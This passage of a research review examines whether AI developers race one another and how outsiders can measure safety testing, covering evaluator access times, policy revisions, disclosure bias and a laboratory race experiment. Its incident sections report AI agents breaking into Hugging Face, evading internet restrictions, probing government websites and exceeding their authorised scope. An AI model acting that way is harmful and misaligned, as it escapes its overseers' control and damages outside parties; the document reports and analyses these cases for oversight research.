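A developer may also cite safety to support rules that burden its rivals. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $50 million, so the larger company might support the rule mainly to gain an advantage. Its public support would look the same if its motive were safety. At the first Senate hearing, Sam Altman asked that new laws not obstruct smaller companies and open-source models, which is evidence against this motive in OpenAI's case, though he gave up nothing by asking.

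Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which would lose sales, has called export controls misguided. Each company's position matches its commercial interest, so neither is strong evidence of whether China is racing.

The third motive is to raise money. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's prediction, in an investor deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Investors who believe that have a reason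 to invest immediately.

### The dispute over the US–China race

Transformer argues that technology companies have promoted the story of a US–China race and profited from it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a Californian AI safety bill on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. A review by He and Heeks of writing about an "AI cold war" found that critics make the same point about technology companies and defence contractors. It also found that the story rests largely on governments' view of AI as a matter of national security.

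There is good evidence that these companies benefited, but it is much harder to show that American officials believe in a race because companies told them to. Transformer itself traces American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials could have formed their belief from that plan rather than from what companies told them.

The second part of the argument is that China isn't racing towards AGI. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. But Chinese plans are strategic texts too, so a government that wanted to hide a race would leave it out of them. Conduct is better evidence, and the Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would probably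 require. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI, so companies could be racing without a state programme.

Other writers regard the competition as real. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, dates a new era of competition to late 2022, when the United States restricted chip exports and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Graylin, who criticizes Washington's strategy, still accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". He objects instead to the idea of a single finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage.

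A statement that serves the speaker's interests can be true, but it provides little evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing. A company that wants lighter regulation would announce a race 90 percent of the time if there were one and 80 percent of the time if there weren't. Hearing the announcement should raise the researcher's estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. If the speaker would instead lose business by announcing a race, and would do so 30 percent of the time if there were one and 5 percent if there weren't, the estimate should rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or 86 percent.

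The critics have interests as well, so readers can't settle the dispute by looking at who funds each side. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, which it lists among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of containing China.

Talk of a race could also help cause one, as Transformer warns. It reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

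Whether a false alarm has lasting effects depends on how the two sides respond. Suppose each country speeds up by half as much as it expects the other to, and China wrongly believes that the United States has sped up by 10 units. China speeds up by 5, the United States responds with 2.5, and the effect fades as each side learns what the other is really doing. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint can both be stable at the same level of risk. A false alarm could then start a race that continues after both sides discover the mistake.

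### Getting past the rhetoric

One remedy is to compare what the same person says to different audiences. Babic and Wong (2026) observe that Anthropic emphasises safety at home while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promotes the idea of an arms race abroad. These positions can be consistent, since someone could fear both an accident and a Chinese lead. The comparison is more useful when both audiences hear the same factual claim. In its investor deck, Anthropic predicted a lead that nobody could overcome, and Amodei wrote in a public essay on China that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Such consistency suggests that he believes the claim, but the claim also appeals to both investors and policymakers worried about China. It would be stronger evidence of belief if he repeated the claim to an audience that disliked it.

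A researcher could also measure how a developer's audience affects what it says. Suppose a government asks for comments on AI policy, and the developer's mentions of China then rise from 5 to 25 per 10,000 words in its submissions to government, but only from 2 to 4 in its talks to engineers. News about China reaches both audiences, so subtracting the second rise from the first leaves a rise of 18 per 10,000 words that probably reflects lobbying.

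Private documents that later become public are often more candid than public statements, but they can also be meant to persuade, as memos to staff are. The 2017 briefing was private, yet it looked like a sales pitch to an official. Budgets, schedules and records of computing use are more reliable because people inside the company need them to be accurate. However, these records tend to become public through leaks and lawsuits, so researchers see more of them from companies in trouble.

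A commitment can separate sincere speakers from insincere ones if an insincere speaker would lose more than they gain by making it and a sincere speaker would gain more than they lose. Suppose the insincere speaker would gain 2 and the sincere speaker 10. A commitment that requires giving up 5 is then informative, but one that requires giving up 1 isn't, because both kinds of speaker would make it. Similarly, a company's safety policy is informative only if the company would lose a lot by breaking it.

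Putting money behind a claim can also create a new motive to exaggerate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and that this required a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund suggests that he meant what he wrote about the expansion, but he also profits from it if others believe him.

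The most useful remedy is to test whether statements predict actions. A researcher could adapt Li's regression to frontier developers by using mentions of rivals in place of AI talk, and research computing in place of hiring. Private developers hold no earnings calls, so the researcher would need to use interviews, blog posts and submissions instead, and would have only about half a dozen companies to compare with themselves over time.

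A positive result would be ambiguous. A developer that mentions Google and then buys more chips may be reacting to Google, or it may have decided on the purchase months earlier and used Google to justify it to investors. A negative result wouldn't rule out racing, because a developer worried about a rival may prefer to say nothing, as Ju's alternative hypothesis allows. The researcher would learn more by adding the date of the rival's launch to the regression. If mentions of the rival predict extra spending only after a launch, they may reflect a real response. If they predict it equally well in months without a launch, they are more likely to be part of the developer's usual case for spending more.

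## Measuring safety choices that happen inside companies

The most worrying prediction of the race models is that developers take less care when a rival gets close. This prediction is about choices that outsiders may be unable to see, such as skipping a test, overruling a warning or quietly postponing a release. When a developer brings a launch forward, by contrast, outsiders at least see the launch.

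Suppose three developers each launch a model after four weeks of testing, with the same published results. The first had planned four weeks. The second had planned eight but stopped halfway because a rival was about to launch. The third had planned two, found a serious problem, fixed it and tested again. Only the second behaved as the race hypothesis predicts, but an outside observer could not tell which developer that was.

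People inside a company may not notice a decline in care either. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation breaks a safety norm, suffers no disaster, and comes to treat the breach as normal. Nobody has to decide to be less careful, so the records may not contain any such decision. A company can complete every required safety process while this happens, so a count of completed tests is a poor measure of care.

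Barkett and colleagues base their account on the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which rarely happens at an organisation that hasn't had a disaster. They acknowledge that the cases show how care can decline but not how often the decline ends in disaster.

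Researchers who study AI developers rely on proxies for how careful a company is about safety, such as days of testing, outsiders' access to models, the timing of safety reports, policy changes, staffing, departures and accidents. Any of these can change even when the company has become no more or less careful.

### Days of testing

Testing time is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much testing a company did. Suppose people can work through 25 test questions a day, so a set of 500 takes them 20 days. If software can run 500 a day, a company could run 2,500 in five days. Its testing time would fall by 75 percent while the number of test questions rose fivefold.

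OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes automated tests run throughout training and again on the launched version, so much of the work came before any final testing period. Instead of commissioning new human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, OpenAI reused difficult prompts from recent models because models still did badly on them. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only 51 percent of one set and 46 percent of another, so the prompts were hard enough to be informative. But old prompts may miss a new model's particular weaknesses, and a shorter test could be either more efficient or less thorough.

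The best-known claim about testing time comes from an April 2025 Financial Times investigation of OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised it as a cut from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said testing took six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, and linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. All three articles describe the same investigation, so a researcher should count them as one source.

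The claim that some testers had only days is hard to dismiss because eight sources support it. The comparison with GPT-4 is less secure. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but didn't state in the system card how long each expert had access. The six months reported for GPT-4 may cover a whole testing programme, while the days may be the time individual testers got at the end of one. OpenAI had also moved from rare, large releases to frequent, smaller ones, and a small improvement on a well-tested model may need less testing than GPT-4 did.

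### The week before GPT-4o

The most detailed evidence of compressed testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In a Washington Post article that July, republished by the Sun Journal, three people said that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's new policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The staff had to finish the tests in a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

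A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. He agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he and the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The team held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners. Both sides agree that the tests were rushed and took a week, but they disagree about whether this made the tests worse.

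A dataset could record GPT-4o's testing period as one week or about ten, depending on which tests it counted. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes the model's system card, according to which outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before launch.

The Post did not report why OpenAI's leaders had chosen 13 May, but families suing the company have since offered an explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that Sam Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google and made proper testing impossible. According to PPC Land, they also claim that the new date was one day before Google launched a competing Gemini model, and that the change cut months of planned evaluation to seven days. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie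 Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another family alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team.

If the allegations are right, GPT-4o is the clearest known example of a rival's move reducing a developer's safety effort. But the plaintiffs benefit if OpenAI looks careless, and some of their evidence is not new, since the Carrier complaint repeats the remark about the launch party from the Post's article. If Altman moved the launch by only a few days, Google's date could account for a few lost days of testing but not for the claimed months. The lawyers would need a dated schedule showing when OpenAI originally planned to launch and which tests it planned to run before then.

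Courts have also heard sworn testimony about safety reviews at OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a deposition in which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a secondhand account, reports a former employee's testimony that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an allegation in a complaint, but these accounts are about whether a review took place, and neither identifies a rival's move that led someone to avoid it.

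### Time and access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators provide a second record of testing. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 and shared some of its own test results. OpenAI then launched the model three days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the short testing period might look like a response to a rival.

GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's existing reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI described it as "not a frontier model". A company that matched its testing to the expected danger might therefore have given METR seven days to test the model even if it had no rivals. Those seven days also don't show how long OpenAI itself tested the model.

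The table shows some of the evaluation periods that miclchen collected from public documents. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so the list is only a starting point for a dataset. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Reported access or working time |
|---|---|---|---|
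| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
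| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI models rose from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks that summer, even though the Financial Times reported cuts to testing in April. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell between November 2025 and February 2026, but that compares only two models. Measurement error is also large. OpenAI reports 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR reports three weeks.

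In 2025, four of these models came out within a week of another developer's flagship. Evaluators had about 7 days each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, about 21 with GPT-5 and about 8 with Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not in any of the close pairs counted earlier for that year, had less than a week. With so few models and different evaluators, the table cannot show whether testing time is linked to rivals' launches.

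In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish the time evaluators get from what they can do with the model and what the company tells them about its training data, safeguards and own tests. With black-box access, evaluators can only enter prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings or lets evaluators retrain it on their own data, and white-box access reveals everything. A company could halve the time and still make an evaluation more rigorous by giving evaluators white-box instead of black-box access.

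The amount of testing depends on the number of evaluators as well as the length of access. Five people working for 20 days provide 100 person-days, while 20 people working for seven days provide 140. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they argue that longer access is better. They also warn that a developer may change the model during a long evaluation, so evaluators may test something quite different from the product.

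Even so, they conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 comes closest to that in the table, because METR received its first version four weeks before launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. This is better evidence of a constraint than the number of days an evaluator had, because Apollo identified something it couldn't do.

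### When system cards appear

A developer that launches a model without its system card may have released it before finishing its safety work, or may have finished the work and been slow to write it up. The delay measures how long the public waits for the evidence, which matters in itself, but it is only indirect evidence about testing.

The delay between GPT-4o's launch and its system card is ambiguous. The card describes red-teaming that continued until late June 2024, so OpenAI can't have completed it until about six weeks after launch. OpenAI may have launched too early, or it may have kept testing after launch and waited to include the results. If it had stopped testing in May and published at once, the delay would have been shorter and looked better on this measure, even though the company had done less testing.

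GPT-4.5's system card, by contrast, is dated 27 February 2025, the day the model launched, but METR had only a week to evaluate the model. A prompt report can therefore follow a short outside evaluation. A company can also publish reports more punctually by preparing a standard template in advance.

### Policies that mention rivals

Safety policies are easier to compare over time because companies publish them and date them. Two have included conditions that depend directly on competitors.

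In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under this clause, OpenAI would be responding to a rival's lack of safeguards rather than its speed. A reaction function for safety would therefore need separate slopes for how fast the rival moves and how careful it is.

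Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This condition resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader's safety rises with its lead. It also allows the leader to hold back while a follower continues, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

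These clauses are strong evidence that both companies considered rivals when writing their safety policies, but weaker evidence about what the companies do. OpenAI might never use its permission to relax safeguards, or it might have relaxed them in the same circumstances without the clause. Anthropic might have abandoned its earlier pledge partly because it had become hard to say which safeguards would be adequate. Companies also write these policies for regulators and customers, so the policies can contain strategic rhetoric.

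Labelling a revision only "stronger" or "weaker" would also lose information. Anthropic's 2026 policy weakened the commitment to pause but added regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work. A researcher could record each commitment separately, then check whether the company kept it when doing so became hard. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would help, because outsiders could compare the dates of the announcement and the rival's release.

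### Safety staff and departures

Researchers can use the number of people working on safety as a proxy for effort, but the result depends on whether they count those people or calculate their share of the workforce. If a company goes from 50 safety staff among 500 employees to 100 among 2,000, its safety staff has doubled but their share has halved, from 10 to 5 percent. The share might have fallen because the company neglected safety, or because it hired salespeople who have no effect on testing.

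Reorganisations are even harder to interpret. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on existential risks from far more advanced AI, then spread its members across other parts of the company within a year. A list of employees can't show whether this weakened the work by removing its leadership and budget, or improved it by placing researchers closer to product decisions.

Departures are more informative when people explain them. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, complained that safety work was rushed to meet a shipping date. He left three months before Google's May event, so his complaint suggests that the rushing was not only a response to that event.

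Other departures have several possible causes. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, also left in May 2024, but as a board member he had voted to remove Altman the previous November, and that dispute may have contributed to his departure. Even without a dispute, more people leave as a team grows. If 10 percent of staff leave each year, a team of 50 loses five people and a team of 100 loses ten.

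The number of people who criticise a company also depends on what they are free to say. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding that AI companies release workers from confidentiality agreements. If a company agreed, public criticism of it might rise even as it treated its critics better.

### Accidents and the companies that report them

Accidents matter more than paperwork, but the number the public hears about depends on several steps:

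reported incidents = tests × rate of incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and ten of them produce an incident. It detects two of the incidents and discloses one. The next year there are again ten incidents, but the company has installed better monitoring. It detects eight and discloses all of them. The number of publicly known incidents rises from one to eight, although the true number is unchanged and the company has become more careful.

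The incidents of summer 2026 show why detection and disclosure matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An OpenAI security engineer said staff learned of the breakout only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the agents had attacked an organisation with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

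Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise across the industry that summer, at least partly because one disclosure prompted others. Anthropic also attributed three cases to the same misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor that ran its tests, so a researcher might reasonably count them as one failure.

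In the OpenAI case, the nonprofit LASST, which is suing the company, alleges that OpenAI disabled the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be able to switch off such safeguards, because leaving them on can hide a model's capabilities. Switching them off can be part of a more rigorous test, but it makes secure containment more important. A proxy that treated disabled safeguards as a sign of carelessness would penalise the most thorough testers.

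In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own safety policies, has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and withheld details of those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that "every major AI lab" has identified the same problem, and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

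Researchers can't calculate a rate from the figure of 80 without the number of tests, or compare it with figures for developers that haven't answered the same question. California blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Even if a court agrees, that wouldn't establish that the company was racing, because a company without rivals could also want to grow quickly.

### How disclosure and leaks distort the comparison

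Suppose a researcher wants to compare how long tests last in competitive periods, when a rival has just launched or is about to, with how long they last in calm ones. In this invented example, the competitive tests last 5, 10, 20 and 25 days, an average of 15. The calm tests last 15, 20, 25 and 40 days, an average of 25. The true gap is 10 days.

If the company discloses only tests of 20 days or more, the researcher sees averages of 22.5 and 28.3 days, a gap of 5.8 days. This rule hides two short tests from competitive periods but only one from calm periods, so it removes more evidence from the periods when the company was under pressure.

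Leaks usually have the opposite bias. People are more likely to call a reporter about a five-day test they think was reckless than about a 40-day test they found satisfactory. The table shows the result of combining the two kinds of evidence if leaks reveal every test of ten days or less.

| Evidence used | Competitive average | Calm average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tests | 15 days | 25 days | 10 days |
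| Company disclosures only | 22.5 | 28.3 | 5.8 |
| Company disclosures and leaks | 15 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Leaks for competitive periods, disclosures for calm ones | 7.5 | 28.3 | 20.8 |

Adding leaks changes the estimated gap from too small to too large, because leaks recover both missing competitive tests but not the 15-day calm test. The estimate in the last row is twice the true gap. A similar problem affects the comparison between OpenAI's recent testing, which is known from anonymous accounts, and its long testing programme for GPT-4, part of which was described by the company itself.

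What a company discloses can also change with competition. If the company publishes every result from calm periods but only the 25-day test from competitive periods, both published averages are 25 days and the published results show no gap.

A researcher can reduce the problem by counting the models for which the company said nothing. Suppose the researcher knows that there were four tests in each period and that the company disclosed every test of 20 days or more. The missing tests must then have lasted between 0 and 20 days, so the true gap is between 0 and 15 days. If the researcher doesn't know the disclosure rule and can assume only that no test exceeded 40 days, the gap could be anywhere from −10 to 20 days, and even its direction is uncertain.

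Companies can be selective about results as well as duration, and a longer test doesn't help outsiders if the company publishes only the reassuring results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed the safeguards.

### The pauses and the cancelled launch of 2026

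In 2026, several developers interrupted valuable work while their rivals continued. None would have done so if competition simply drove developers to the lowest possible level of safety.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

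In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluating and using its most capable models when they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

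These decisions set OpenAI back, but it is hard to measure by how much. Dave and colleagues estimate that OpenAI beats its own best test score about every 79 days. A two-week pause would lengthen that interval by 18 percent if it delayed the next advance by the full two weeks, but the delay could be much shorter if staff spent the time on other necessary work. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint because OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for a particular month.

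None of these decisions appears to have followed a rival's launch. The reported triggers were incidents and test results, and OpenAI also faced legal and political pressure. California opened its formal investigation in September 2026, the month OpenAI shelved the model. There was also a commercial reason, since customers may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have paused in August in response to the other's restraint, but both had their own incidents to deal with that summer.

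The pauses are evidence against the claim that rivals make restraint impossible, but weaker evidence against the claim that rivals reduce it. Suppose a racing developer would pause after 30 percent of alarming incidents and a non-racing developer after 60 percent. A researcher who initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be racing or not should respond to a pause by lowering the probability that it is racing from 50 percent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33 percent.

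Some race models, including Fudenberg and Koh's, also allow for restraint. To apply their model to the cancelled launch, outsiders would need to know how far ahead OpenAI thought it was and whether it would have stopped sooner without competitors.

Public pauses are also a selected sample. A company has reason to announce one after an embarrassing accident, to show that it has reacted. A manager who moves a launch from March to April to finish testing may never tell anyone outside the company. If such unannounced delays become rarer when competition increases, care could decline while announced pauses become more common.

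### What new rules could make measurable

A reporting standard would help most if it fixed the measurements in advance. Under McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard, developers would report the exact model version they tested, the safeguards in use, any notable disagreement about the results, and how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The Post reported that OpenAI's internal safety advisers would have "limited time" to analyse the GPT-4o results. A report that followed STREAM would state the length of that time, which researchers could then compare with the figures for other models.

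The standard dates from 2025, initially covers tests for chemical and biological risks, and measures the quality of reporting rather than of the tests themselves. Because it is voluntary, a company can follow it when results are reassuring and say little about other results. The reports will become useful data once each developer follows the standard for every major model.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety information when they release new frontier models and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Researchers who compare reported incidents before and after these dates will have to allow for the increase that compulsory reporting causes by itself.

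Government testing could provide another record. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. If the centre published when it received each model and how long it had to test it, researchers would no longer depend on developers for that information.

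A mandatory minimum testing time would make testing time less useful as a measure of racing, even if it improved safety. In the earlier example, a 20-day minimum would raise the competitive average to 21.25 days and the calm average to 26.25. The gap would fall from 10 days to five because the rule would prevent the shortest tests. Companies might still respond to competition by assigning fewer people or choosing easier tests, so researchers would also need to measure staffing and test difficulty.

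Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could record safety choices that no published report contains. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could save each planned test schedule and launch date before a rival acted, then record what changed and the reasons managers gave. They could also count the warnings managers overruled and the launches managers postponed without announcing it. The records would not cover the period before the evaluators arrived, and they would help outside researchers only if the evaluators could publish them, perhaps after a delay.

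Close contact can also weaken oversight. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and how trust between the company and the regulator replaced independent checks. Embedded evaluators would be more credible if the developer could not choose, pay or dismiss them, and if they reported to someone outside the company.

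Mandatory audits could solve selective disclosure by giving auditors the complete list of models and tests, including cancelled ones. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor with legal powers could compare planned and actual testing for every release, but could reconstruct past decisions only where the company had kept the records.

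Even with complete records, auditors would need time to collect enough data. In the invented example, test lengths have a standard deviation of about 10 days within each period, so detecting a true gap of 10 days with 80 percent power would take about 16 independent tests in each period, or 32 in all. Andrews and Farboodi's four developers made 16 major releases in 2025. If releases continued at that pace, half of them came in calm periods, and auditors had every testing record from January 2027, they would have enough data by the end of 2028.

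## Race experiments with human participants

In a laboratory race, the researcher writes the rules, decides what winning is worth and sees every safety choice without needing companies to open their records. The researcher can also assign rivals, leads and risks at random, which nobody can do with real developers. But the people making the choices are usually volunteers playing for a few pounds.

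The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han appears to be the only published one in which people act as companies in an AI race. Two related methods are older: patent-race experiments, which economists have run for more than twenty years, and the simulation games that policy professionals play.

### The rules of the AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so participants could not plan risky moves for a known final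 round.

Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was split if participants tied.

Choosing Unsafe raised a participant's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their risk equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, choosing Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum gave them a 30 percent risk.

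The table gives the expected earnings, in units, of participants who make the same choice in every round.

| Participant | Opponent | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

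Under the two higher maximums, a pair that always plays Safe does far better than a pair that always plays Unsafe. But against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, playing Unsafe does slightly or much better than playing Safe. A player can also beat an opponent who always plays Safe with a single Unsafe move, which gives a lead of half a step, because the smallest lead wins everything, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In a nine-round race, that move carries a risk of only 10 percent even under the 90 percent maximum.

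### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time under the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent under the 90 percent maximum. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −6 to +7 percentage points for the difference, so a large effect is unlikely. The link with the gambles was weak, statistically insignificant and, if anything, opposite to the predicted direction.

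Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10 percent treatment, in which participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. This rate is significantly higher than in the other two groups in simple tests, but those tests treat the two members of a pair as independent, and their choices were positively correlated. Each risk level also ran on different dates with a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent risk group and 23 percent of the 60 percent risk group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for pairing and participants' backgrounds.

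### Matching an opponent's Unsafe move

The findings that gave the paper its title came from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, excluding the first round because nobody had yet seen an opponent move. Their logistic regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe).

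The coefficient on the opponent's previous Unsafe move is 0.640 in one full version of the regression and 0.607 in another, which also includes the participant's own first-round choice. Exponentiating these coefficients gives odds ratios of about 1.9 and 1.8. With an odds ratio of 1.9, a participant who would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time after a Safe move by the opponent would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe move. Unsafe is then 1.3 times as likely, although its odds are 1.9 times as high. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from about 1.3 to 2.8, so the response could be modest or strong.

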